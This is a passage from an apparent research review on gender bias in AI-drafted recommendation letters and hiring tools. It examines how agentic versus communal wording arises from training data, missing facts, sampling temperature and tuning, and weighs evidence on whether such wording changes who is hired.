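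The stereotypical suggestions, by contrast, did not significantly affect the characters' gender. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of the biased model in *Contaminated Collaboration*. But when people writing alone gave a president a gender, they nearly always chose a man, so suggestions had little room to increase the imbalance. A one-word suggestion is also easier to ignore than a paragraph, and it does not determine which of a person's achievements to include.

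Most of these results concern who appears in a story rather than how agentic the description is. In an additional analysis, Baumler and Daumé found that stories written with suggestions sometimes portrayed women more positively but with less agency. People also accepted only some counter-stereotypical ideas. When the software suggested a threatening female president, they wrote about female presidents more often than people without suggestions did, but made them benevolent.

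Both experiments with slanted suggestions show that people bring their own stereotypes to their writing. The unaided students wrote more agentic essays about men, and the unaided storytellers wrote far more male than female presidents, detectives and doctors. A model's suggestions can therefore make a writer's text more or less stereotyped than it would have been without them, depending on what the model suggests and how much of it the writer keeps.

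### How much people change a draft

Many people who write references and reviews already use models. Klein (2024) reports in *Teachers Use This High Tech Hack to Knock Out Recommendation Letters* that about a third of American high school teachers had used AI to help with recommendation letters. In *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications*, the share of letters with signs of AI use rose from 5.0% to 17.6% in a year. JPMorgan lets managers use AI for performance reviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025).

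According to AAMC's *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, some medical faculty have a model write a draft and then edit it, while others write the draft themselves and have the model edit it. The model has more influence over which achievements go in when it writes the draft. None of these sources measures how much people change a model's draft of a letter or review. Students in *Contaminated Collaboration* were asked how much they had edited the suggestions, but the paper does not report their answers. The best available evidence comes from other kinds of writing.

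In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to revise model drafts until they sounded like their own writing. The drafts were personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, which people had a strong reason to edit. Software that recognises authors showed that the edits moved the drafts towards each person's own style. The edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to what the same people wrote unaided, yet participants felt that both kinds of text represented them equally well. The study measured style in general rather than agentic language, and the unaided texts were for different tasks, which may have exaggerated their distance from the edited drafts. It still suggests that writers can't reliably judge what a model contributed to a letter by whether it sounds like them.

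Doctors' edits to AI-drafted medical notes show what professionals tend to change. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the edits in 713 passages mostly concerned facts, with 40.0% involving tests or procedures and 30.3% symptoms. Only 3.1% involved empathy or politeness. Similarly, in one study covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, doctors made substantive changes to draft replies to patients but kept the pleasantries.

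People do not always keep so much. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of Dutch-speaking clinicians, staff started from the model's draft for 529 of 919 replies, but they kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227 of the replies they sent. Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, watched 77 students write and found that some only asked ChatGPT for opinions on the topic while others had it write the whole essay. Most of the professional writers in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) only needed to polish the final draft, though some had gone back and forth with the chatbot many times to get it.

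If referees edit as these doctors did, they will correct a wrong date or job title more readily than a slant in the wording. An essay about the graduate with the stock-price app could praise the English lessons and exam check-ins but leave out the contest and the pitch competition. Every sentence would be true, so a referee who checked only for factual errors would find nothing to correct.

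## Why a model would widen the gap

Copying the text it learned from would give a model about the same gender gap as that text, so a gap wider than the one in human writing must have a further cause. The model may have fewer facts about the person it describes than a human writer would, or the way developers train and run it may exaggerate small differences. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, though often with measures other than agentic wording.

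### Associations in the training text

If the gap comes from the training text, differences in a model's output should follow differences in that text. This is hard to check because most developers keep their training text private. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted words for men and women in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then gave the model opening phrases about each occupation and counted the gendered words in what it wrote.

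The base model, the version that developers have not yet tuned to follow requests, exaggerated the gender imbalance in the training text. On average, an occupation's gender split was 25 percentage points away from even in the training text and 35 points away in the model's output, like going from a 75–25 split to 85–15.

Part of the increase may come from how the study counted gender. It counted every gendered word in the training text, but in the output it kept only texts whose gendered words were all male or all female. Suppose 75% of gendered words are male and each text contains two, chosen independently. All-male texts would then outnumber all-female texts nine to one, so dropping the mixed texts would raise the male share from 75% to 90%. Real texts usually keep referring to the same person, so the true effect would be smaller. The study also measured how often each gender appears in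 each occupation, not how agentic the descriptions are.

Human recommendation letters contain wording that a model could learn to associate with gender. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, took 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency. They replaced names with placeholders and male terms with female ones, then trained three models to guess each applicant's gender from the resulting text. The best model was right 63.3% of the time. They call this well above chance, but always answering "male" would have been right 69% of the time, because 69% of the letters were for men. A fairer measure is the average of the model's accuracy on women's letters (40%) and men's letters (74%). That average is 57%, compared with 50% for guessing, which suggests a real but weak signal.

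The researchers also masked the words most indicative of gender and retrained the models. The best model's score fell by only about 3 points. Llama 2's fell by 15, but its accuracy was then exactly 69.0%, which suggests it had started labelling every letter male.

The words that pointed to women included "delightful", "wonderful", "emotional" and "children", while "military", "combat", "respectful" and "humble" pointed to men. Some of these probably reflect applicants' careers rather than how referees chose to describe them. "Emotional", "respectful" and "humble" were also among the adjectives Wan and colleagues listed as most typical of ChatGPT's letters for the same genders. Few people would expect "humble" to be more typical of letters about men, so the match hints that models copy human habits of wording and not just a simple stereotype. Three shared words could also be a coincidence,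 since one set of letters was about doctors and the other about people with Wikipedia biographies.

### Filling in missing facts

A prompt that gives only a name and a job leaves the model to make up the rest. A simple formula shows how this could produce a gap. Suppose a share w of a letter's content comes from supplied facts and the remaining 1 − w comes from a stereotype. If the facts are equally agentic for men and women:

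agency gap = (1 − w) × stereotyped difference

In the table, the facts are 60% agentic for everyone, and the stereotype is 65% agentic for men and 45% for women.

| Share from facts (w) | Agency level, men | Agency level, women | Agency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 61% | 57% | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 60.5% | 58.5% | 2 points |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

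A manager who has worked with Daniela for six years might take 90% of a reference from facts and the rest from a stereotype, which gives a gap of 2 points. A chatbot that has only her name and job would rely entirely on the same stereotype, and its gap would be 20 points. If this is the main cause, models should look much less biased when users supply a detailed biography, and people should look much more biased when they write about a stranger from only a name and a job.

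The letters in LABE fit the first prediction, because the gap was about half as wide in letters with context. In the formula, w would be roughly 0.5 for those letters if it was zero for the others. But the prompts and the people also differed, so a cleaner test would keep the same people and add facts a few at a time.

GPT-4o mini's résumés are consistent with this, since a clear disadvantage for women appeared only when the model had to invent a career. The students in *Contaminated Collaboration* are harder to explain this way, because they worked from the same biographies as the model and still had a wider gap. A writer can have the facts and not use them, so w depends on the writer as well as on the prompt.

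### The test of invented sentences

The formula also implies that, within a single set of letters, sentences based on the biography should have little or no agency gap, while invented sentences should have a wide one. Wan and colleagues ran a similar test on their 2023 letters from ChatGPT and Alpaca.

They used an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, to compare each sentence in a letter with the whole biography. They counted a sentence as invented if the biography did not support it. They then tested whether the invented sentences were less agentic than the full letters for women, and more agentic for men. They did the same for formality and positivity.

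In both models' letters, the women's invented sentences were less agentic than their full letters, with p-values far below 0.001. Wan and colleagues conclude that the models amplify gender bias when they make things up. But the men's invented sentences were almost certainly less agentic than their full letters too. The p-value for men was 1.00 in both models. In a one-sided test, no difference would give a p-value of about 0.5, so a value of 1.00 means that the result was far in the opposite direction from the one tested.

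The same thing happened with the other two measures. In all six comparisons, men's and women's invented sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction.

| Model and measure | Women: p-value for "lower than full letter" | Men: p-value for "higher than full letter" | Direction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, agency | < 0.001 | 1.00 | Lower |
| Alpaca, agency | < 0.001 | 1.00 | Lower |
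| ChatGPT, formality | 1.00 | < 0.001 | Higher |
| Alpaca, formality | < 0.001 | 1.00 | Lower |
| ChatGPT, positivity | 1.00 | < 0.001 | Higher |
| Alpaca, positivity | 0.99 | < 0.001 | Higher |

Wan and colleagues tested for a fall in women's letters and a rise in men's, so any shift that affects both groups will look like bias in one of them. For instance, a shift towards more positive language looks like favouritism towards men, even though women's letters shifted the same way.

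To show that invention widens the agency gap, one has to compare the size of the two drops:

gap in invented sentences − gap in full letters = women's drop − men's drop

Suppose the full letters are 60% agentic for men and 55% for women, a gap of 5 points. If the invented sentences are 50% and 45% agentic, both groups have dropped by 10 points and the gap is still 5. If they are 50% and 40%, the gap has doubled. If both are 45%, the gap has disappeared. All three cases could produce the p-values in the table. The published results do not give the size of the drops, so they do not show whether invention widens the gap, narrows it or leaves it unchanged.

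The drop itself probably occurs because sentences that a biography can't support tend to be warm or neutral, while the facts in a biography tend to be achievements. The entailment model would classify "It is a pleasure to recommend her" as invented, for example, along with most remarks about what someone is like to work with.

In Wan and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT was given the same biography for both genders and invented an "infectious personality" for a female comedian and "natural comedic talent" for a male one. They chose these examples by hand, but their letters are public, so anyone could measure the agency gap separately in the supported and invented sentences, ideally with the newer classifier.

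### Choosing the most typical words

The software that runs a model can also exaggerate a small difference when it picks each word. Suppose the next word in a letter is either "decisive" or "warm", and the model gives "decisive" a probability of 55% for a man and 45% for a woman. If the software picks words according to these probabilities, the gap is 10 points. But developers can lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. With two options and a temperature of T, a word with probability p gets a new probability of:

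p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

| Temperature | "Decisive" for men | "Decisive" for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 57% | 43% | 14 points |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Always the likelier word | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Low temperatures can also narrow the gap. If the probability of "decisive" were 65% for men and 55% for women, software that always picked the most likely word would write "decisive" for everyone, and the gap would fall from 10 points to zero. The effect on a whole letter depends on how many word choices widen the gap and how many narrow it, which only an experiment can show.

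Thaler and colleagues tried four settings, including a temperature of 0.7 and two that rule out unlikely words. The setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often women appeared. This is some evidence against a large effect, but jobs differ so much in how often women appear that even a meaningful effect of temperature could explain only a small share of the variation. The lowest temperature they tested was also only 0.7, which widens the gap by just 4 points in the example above.

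The studies of agentic language do not test whether sampling temperature widens the gap. Wan and Chang ran LABE at the models' default settings, and *Contaminated Collaboration* ran its model at a temperature of 1.0, where this effect disappears. Repeating either study at several temperatures would take little work.

### Tuning on examples and preferences

Developers usually tune a base model in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs or rankings of answers to produce the kind that raters favour. This second step could narrow a model's writing much as a low temperature does. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) summarises research that traces part of the narrowing to "typicality bias", human raters' tendency to favour familiar text.

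A formula for preference tuning shows why this might widen the gap. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give it as follows, where the reward is the score for an answer, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and ∝ means "proportional to":

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

Now suppose raters reward familiarity, so that the reward includes a × log(base probability). For this part of the reward, the formula becomes:

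tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + aβ)

This is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + aβ). If aβ is 1, the temperature is 0.5, and the 10-point gap between men and women for "decisive" grows to about 20 points. The wider gap would appear even at a temperature setting of 1, because the change is now in the model itself.

The evidence for the first link in this chain is mixed. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two families of open models write very short stories at each stage of training, and measured how predictable each story was to a model from the other family. Tuning made the stories more predictable, by about 7% to 9% in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. But nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before the models learned from preferences. By this measure, the example answers matter more than the raters' taste. The study did not examine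 gender.

Tuning has sometimes reduced gender imbalance instead. In Thaler and colleagues' study, the average distance from an even gender split fell from 35 points in the base model to 21 after supervised fine-tuning. It was 25 after preference tuning, but by then the model showed women too often in most occupations rather than too rarely. The preferred answers in the preference data had a smaller gender imbalance (12.8%) than the rejected ones (20.4%), which may help explain the shift. Women were still less common in manual jobs than in other jobs.

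The base model completed sentences while the tuned versions answered questions, so tuning may not explain all of the difference between them. The preference data came from another model's judgements, so it is weak evidence of what human raters prefer. A model can also write about more female engineers and still describe them in less agentic language than male ones.

A study of race suggests that tuning can hide bias in one kind of test and increase it in another. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. When they asked directly whether "black" went with guilt, weapons or other negative things, the rate of biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the tuned one. When they had the models pair "black" and "white" with such words, without mentioning race, the rate rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be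 unbiased. They also examined the model's internal activity and found that tuning made it more likely to treat the two words as colours. They argue that the model therefore fails to apply what it learned about avoiding racial bias.

However, the result may have more to do with colours than with race. The rate was almost unchanged, at 93.6%, when the prompt stated that the words were colours, but only 38.5% when Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead. A reference letter that uses "she" throughout makes gender clear, so it is closer to the test with names, in which the tuned model showed no bias against Black people. The study therefore gives little reason to expect tuning to widen the agency gap in letters.

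Testing this explanation would require measuring the agency gap in letters before and after tuning, which no experiment described here did. OLMo's developers have released every stage of the model, so the test could be run on it with LABE's prompts and classifier.

### Leanings towards agency or communion

Tuning can also change how agentic a model's writing is overall. Christian and colleagues studied reward models, which developers build from existing language models and use to score answers during preference tuning. They asked these models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked every possible one-word answer by its score. Reward models built from Meta's Llama gave higher scores to agentic words such as "freedom" and "success", while those built from Google's Gemma favored communal words such as "love" and "friends".

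The difference was already present in the original language models. To see whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. The difference narrowed during training, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Another team's reward models, trained by a somewhat different method, still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs.

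One-word answers may not predict how a model writes at length. In the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected, a newer Gemma model used more agency words for daughters than any other model. Christian and colleagues also did not compare men with women, so their result concerns how much agency language a model uses rather than the gender gap.

Tuning can change the gap by changing the overall level of agentic language, even if it treats men and women alike. Suppose texts are 90% agentic for men and 80% for women, so the odds of an agentic sentence are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. If tuning halves the odds for both, the levels become 82% and 67%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 15. A model could therefore look more biased than people because its writing is warmer. But this effect would explain little of LABE's result for professor reviews. Lowering the students' reviews to ChatGPT's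 agency level in the same way would widen their gap from about 0.9 points to 1.3, while ChatGPT's gap was 3.3.

### Gendered instructions

A prompt can also produce a gap directly. *Contaminated Collaboration* gives the clearest evidence for any of these causes, because changing the system prompt created a wide gap in the model's essays even though the biographies stayed the same. Supplying facts therefore does not protect against an instruction to stereotype. The biased prompt cut women's agency level by slightly more than half. If the neutral essays show what the facts alone would produce, less than half of the content in the biased essays about women came from the facts, even if the stereotype contained no agency.

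This cause explains little about everyday use, because hardly anyone tells a chatbot that men are driven and women are warm. It matters more when a company writes the system prompt and its users never see it. It also cannot explain the gaps in LABE, whose standard prompts do not ask the model to treat men and women differently.

### Warmth and competence inside a model

Another approach is to look for stereotypes in the model's internal workings. Wu, Li and Xue (2026), in *SCoUT*, studied warmth and competence, which overlap with communion and agency, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model pairs drawn from 98 social groups, such as doctors, housekeepers and CEOs, and asked which group in each pair was warmer or more competent. From the answers they calculated a score for each group. The method assumes that each group has a hidden score u with some random variation σ, and that the chance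 of the model choosing group i over group j is:

P(i over j) = Φ[(u_i − u_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²)]

Φ converts the difference into a probability, so two groups with equal scores each win half the time.

They then searched the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, for activity that predicted these scores. The best heads ranked the groups in nearly the same order as the scores, with correlations of up to 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. The best of thousands of heads will correlate well partly by chance, so changing their activity gives stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues pushed the selected heads' activity towards or away from warmth while the model wrote reviews of professors, then scored the reviews with Wan and Chang's classifier. The table shows the average communal score, calculated from their results for four racial groups.

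| Push | Reviews of men | Reviews of women |
|---|---|---|
| Away from warmth | 42.7 | 38.6 |
| None | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| Towards warmth | 86.5 | 86.5 |

The push changed the communal score by much more than the gap between men and women. It worked for every group except Hispanic men; reviews of them became slightly more communal when Wu and colleagues pushed away from warmth. Without a push, reviews of men were slightly more communal than reviews of women, which is the opposite of the stereotype and of LABE's result for the smaller Llama 3 8B.

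These heads can therefore change how communal the model's writing is, but the experiment does not show that they cause a gender gap, and there was no gap of the expected kind to explain. Researchers could test whether the heads cause a gap by taking a model that describes Daniel more agentically than Daniela, checking whether changing the name changes the heads' activity, and then holding that activity constant to see whether the gap closes.

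## Whether agentic wording changes who is hired or promoted

The argument that the agency gap harms women has five steps. A model drafts a reference for Daniela in less agentic language than it would use for Daniel. Her manager edits the draft but leaves much of the slant. The people who read the reference think less of her because of the wording, and some of them give the job to someone else. Because many managers use the same few models, this happens to many women.

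Some models write such drafts, and the students in *Contaminated Collaboration* kept much of a deliberately biased model's slant. Researchers know less about how readers respond to the wording. Most of the evidence comes from hiring in universities, and none of the experiments below measured promotions.

### Ratings of real letters

In *Gender and letters of recommendation for academia*, Madera, Hebl and Martin followed their word counts with a second study. Six psychology professors each read about 100 of the letters, plus 25 that all six read. The researchers had removed the names and replaced the pronouns with "he/she". The professors imagined they were filling a junior post in a psychology department and used a nine-point scale to answer four questions about each candidate, such as how willing they would be to hire the person.

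After adjustment for publications, teaching and other parts of the candidates' records, a letter with wording one standard deviation more communal than average scored 0.28 standard deviations lower, or about 0.4 points on the nine-point scale. Agentic wording made no significant difference to ratings. Madera, Hebl and Martin suggest that readers may take agency for granted in academics, or may have judged it from the publications that referees mentioned.

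If that is right, the extra warmth in a model's letter would do the damage, rather than the missing agency. LABE cannot separate the two, but in three of Kaplan and colleagues' seven comparisons, ChatGPT's letters for women had more words of both kinds. By these results, the extra communal words would have hurt the women, and the extra agentic words would have done little to help.

The women's letters were a little over half a standard deviation more communal than the men's. Combined with the link between communal wording and ratings, this gap was associated with a rating about 0.2 points lower for women. The raw difference between men's and women's ratings was similarly small and not statistically significant.

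The study doesn't show that the wording caused the lower ratings. A referee with little to say about a candidate's research may write about how pleasant the candidate is instead, and the professors may have been reacting to the thin account of the research. Candidates with more communal letters also had fewer publications and had taught more courses. The researchers adjusted for both counts, but not for the publications' quality. Half of the communal score came from an LIWC category that counts references to other people, such as "children" and "colleagues", so a letter about teaching could score as communal without calling anyone warm.

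The word counts were also a weak measure of how agentic and communal the letters were. They correlated at only 0.12 to 0.19 with three people's ratings of the same qualities, so they could easily miss a real benefit of agentic wording.

Wan and colleagues later overstated the findings of Madera, Hebl and Martin's study. They write that it found a higher residency match rate for men, meaning that a higher share of men obtained training posts after medical school. But the letters were for psychology faculty posts, and Madera, Hebl and Martin warn that they measured intentions to hire rather than actual hiring. Wan and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that agentic language makes people seem more hireable, but its results did not support that part of the hypothesis.

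### Changing one sentence

An experiment can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the candidate. Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018), in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, had 305 American university professors read a one-page letter for a junior post at a research university. The letters differed only in the candidate's gender and an early passage about research. The professors then rated the candidate's research competence from 1 to 7.

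| What the passage said | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Will be "a solid independent researcher" (control) | 3.78 |
| Enjoys skiing and photography | 3.96 |
| Will be "better than average" at building a research programme | 3.52 |
| Referee is "uncertain" the candidate can be one of the best | 3.43 |
| Lacks the skills to be the best researcher the reader has seen | 2.89 |

Only the openly negative sentence clearly lowered the rating. The drop was 0.89 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a lot for one sentence. Madera and colleagues report that the "uncertain" version also lowered ratings significantly, but the published averages don't support this, because that version scored 0.35 points below the control with a standard error of about 0.22. None of the versions significantly changed the ratings of teaching.

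The candidate's gender made no significant difference to how readers responded. The negative sentence lowered men's scores by 1.25 points and women's by 0.55. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that readers punish women more for the same remark.

Any disadvantage for women would therefore come from how often referees write such sentences about them. Three coders who did not know the applicants' gender counted doubt raisers in the real letters from the 2009 research and found an average of 0.69 per letter for women and 0.55 for men, or one extra for roughly every seven women's letters. Openly negative comments appeared in 14% of letters for women and 10% of letters for men. If each such letter lowers an applicant's score by 0.89 points, the average disadvantage for women is about 0.04 points, all of it falling on the four additional women in every hundred whose letters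 contain such comments.

These sentences raise doubts about ability, so the experiment does not test agentic wording directly. The closest comparison is between the control, which calls the candidate "a solid independent researcher", and the version that replaces this agentic phrase with a personal remark about skiing and photography. The rating did not fall with the replacement, and with groups of this size, a true fall of more than about a quarter of a point is unlikely. But a remark about hobbies does not convey warmth, and both versions included a prediction that the candidate would succeed in building a research programme.

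No experiment described here tested the effect of agentic wording directly, by swapping one agentic sentence in a letter for an equally positive communal one. For example, "She set the schedule for the warehouse move" might become "She kept everyone cheerful during the warehouse move".

### What one sentence could do

In LABE, Wan and Chang found that 57.92% of sentences in ChatGPT's letters for men were agentic, compared with 53.26% for women. This gap of about 4.7 percentage points is half the published D of 9.33. In a 20-sentence letter, it amounts to about one more agentic sentence for a man than for a woman. In the letters that models wrote from supplied biographies, the gap was half as wide, or about one sentence in every two letters.

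That one sentence may do a woman no harm, as the hobbies comparison suggests. The ratings of real letters suggest a larger penalty, assuming the communal words themselves lowered the ratings. Those letters averaged 722 words, including about five communal adjectives, and one more such adjective was associated with a rating about 0.1 points lower on the nine-point scale. In a 400-word letter, where one word is a larger share of the text, the difference would be nearly 0.2 points. Changing a sentence from agentic to communal might therefore lower a rating by about 0.1 standard deviations.

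The table shows how such a shift would affect selection if an employer chose the top 10% of applicants on their letters alone. It assumes that half the applicants are women, that men and women are equally good, and that ratings follow a bell curve. The last row uses the effect of the openly negative sentence, which is probably far larger than the effect of a warm one.

| Drop in women's ratings | Men selected | Women selected |
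|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.7 standard deviations | 15.6% | 4.4% |

A drop of 0.1 standard deviations is too small to notice in a single letter, but it makes a woman about a sixth less likely to be selected than a man. Small differences in an average matter more when only a few people are chosen. But employers rarely decide on letters alone. If the other evidence reduces the drop to a quarter of its size, 10.2% of men and 9.8% of women are selected. Research that Madera and colleagues review also suggests that employers outside universities rely on letters less.

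Small differences can grow when people pass through several rounds of selection. Martell, Lane and Emrich illustrated this with a 1996 computer simulation, which Madera, Hebl and Martin cite. If a group starts half female and goes through three rounds that each select 10.9% of the men and 9.1% of the women, women will make up about 37% of those left. With rates of 10.2% and 9.8%, the share will be about 47%. These figures hold only if nothing corrects the bias along the way. In practice, women who pass a harsher test will be slightly better on average than the men who pass with them, which should help them in the next round if the evaluators notice.

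Widespread use of one model could also give all of an applicant's letters the same slant. Human referees differ, so some will undersell women and others men. An applicant whose three referees write their own letters might have one who undersells her and two who do not. If all three use the same model, all three letters may undersell her. How much harm the model adds depends on what the referees would have written themselves. If their own letters would have had an equally wide agency gap, using a model would leave the average woman no worse off.

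### When agentic wording counts against women

Making a woman's letter more agentic would not necessarily help her. Stereotypes include beliefs about how women should behave, so people may penalize a woman who seems forceful. Rudman and Glick call this "backlash" in a 2001 article that Madera, Hebl and Martin cite. Heilman and colleagues described similar penalties in 2004 for women who succeed at work regarded as male. Heilman and Okimoto later attributed these penalties to an "implied communality deficit", the assumption that such a woman must lack warmth. If they are right, a sentence about kindness could protect a woman whose letter is otherwise highly agentic.

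There is some evidence from job applications that agentic wording affects hiring. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites a study in which women who used less feminine language in their cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. However, less feminine language is not always more agentic, and readers may react differently when a woman praises herself than when a referee praises her.

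Backlash is not universal either. Madera and colleagues summarise experiments by Williams and Ceci in which evaluators of academic candidates preferred women to men, but only when the descriptions presented the women as equally qualified. A letter that leaves a woman's ability in doubt could therefore remove that advantage.

The effect of agentic wording also depends on the job. According to Heilman's "lack of fit" model, evaluators compare their beliefs about a person with what they think the work requires. The professors who marked down communal letters were imagining a post at a research university. A hospital hiring nurses might count the same wording in an applicant's favor. The same agency gap could therefore hurt a woman applying to run a sales team but help her if she applied for a nursing job. Studies that report only the size of the gap can't show which effect it has.

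### Job advertisements and models that recommend jobs

Sometimes the evaluator is a model. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested whether models respond to agentic language in job advertisements. They wrote 20 agentic advertisements, for jobs such as senior sales strategist, and 20 communal ones, for jobs such as patient care coordinator. Six small open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, then played a recruitment agent and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate.

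The candidate profiles differed only in gender. The rest of each profile stated that the person was looking for work and that no other background was available. The study therefore shows how models respond to the language of an advertisement. It did not vary how agentically the candidate was described, so it cannot show whether an agentic reference would raise Daniela's score.

| Advertisement | Women | Men | Women minus men |
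|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |

Women scored 0.82 points lower with agentic advertisements than with communal ones. Men scored 0.26 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kitahara and Yamaguchi did not report testing whether the drop was larger for women, but a rough calculation from their published effect sizes suggests that it was (p ≈ .02).

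Women scored 0.13 points lower than men for the agentic jobs and 0.42 points higher for the communal ones. About three-quarters of the pattern therefore comes from the models recommending communal jobs more strongly to women. The paper describes the result as a penalty for women, but women scored slightly higher than men on average across all 40 advertisements.

The text of the advertisements mattered more than the job titles. The drop for women was still 0.69 points when the models saw only the description, but there was no significant difference when they saw only the title. This comparison does not completely isolate the agentic wording, because a description of patient care reveals the kind of job even without a title. The effect also largely disappeared when the models played job seekers rating their own interest, with women's scores at 8.35 for agentic jobs and 8.47 for communal ones.

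A blank profile probably exaggerates the effect, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge, because gender is the only information the model has. Their models were also much smaller than the leading ones. The likely harm is that a job site shows women fewer openings in sales or management, so they never apply. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes a similar result from a study using job advertisements from India, in which most of the open models tended to recommend equally qualified women for lower-paid jobs.

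### Models that screen applicants

Employers also use software to decide which applicants to interview. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe the case in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and test how language models screen applicants. They built pairs of applicants with the same education and work history but different names, and asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. In the gender test, each of 13 models judged 48,048 pairs, using real advertisements for entry-level jobs.

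GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. It invited only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, and made the same decision for both in about 95% of pairs. Ten of the 12 newer models significantly favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by 5.80 points and the other nine by between 0.18 and 2.12 points. The remaining two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, showed no significant difference.

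Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, but the panel contains only one model from 2023, and evidence from other studies is less clear-cut. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of work by An and colleagues, had already found that OpenAI's GPT gave women higher scores than similar men. The final version of that study used about 361,000 fictitious résumés. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage, so an average for all men would hide which men fared worst.

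*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) had 22 models choose between two CVs and found a preference for women, even though it swapped the male and female names between the CVs. It also tested whether the order of the CVs affected the choice. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models slightly favoured women.

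Tests do not all agree on which gender models favor. In *FAIRE* (2025), models ranked otherwise similar résumés, with 1 as the best position. GPT-4o ranked women higher (an average of 1.15, against 1.50 for men), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked men higher (1.11, against 1.89 for women). *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that the wording of a job advertisement may affect which gender is favored. It cites a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT's evaluations of candidates reproduced that framing.

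### How a model can favour women and still describe them less agentically

These audits may seem to contradict the evidence of an agency gap, but they measure something else. Both applicants in a pair have the same résumé, so the test shows how the model responds to a woman's name when the wording does not change. A study of letters shows how the name changes the wording. In a real application, both effects can operate:

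difference in score = effect of the name + effect of the wording

Suppose a screening model gives Daniela two points more than Daniel, out of 100, when their references are identical, but her real reference is less agentic than his, which lowers her score by one point. She still finishes one point ahead. If the employer removes the names before screening, she loses the two-point advantage and finishes one point behind. She would also finish behind with a human reader who had no preference between men and women but disliked the less agentic wording.

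GPT-4o mini may disadvantage women when it writes their résumés but favour them when it screens applicants. In Guilbeault and colleagues' study, it invented less work experience for women than for men. In *FAIRE*, it gave women a better average rank than men (1.25 against 1.75). The two studies used different résumés, so they don't show how the effects would combine for one applicant. GPT-3.5, in contrast, described men more agentically in LABE and favoured them in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, so a woman could be disadvantaged at both stages if it wrote her reference and screened it.

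Training may help explain the combination. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference for women comes from developers' attempts to correct bias after the main training. Developers can easily test whether a model rejects women more often than men, and adjust it if it does. A difference of one sentence in a 20-sentence letter is harder to notice, so the same training could leave it mostly or entirely unchanged. Nobody has tested this explanation for agentic language.

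How much a model's preference affects the final decision depends on how often people follow its advice. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated model that favoured some racial groups. The participants followed the advice up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. People might respond differently to advice that favours one gender, but if they don't, an employer's choice of screening model could matter more to Daniela than one less agentic sentence in her reference.

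## Advice, persuasion and case notes

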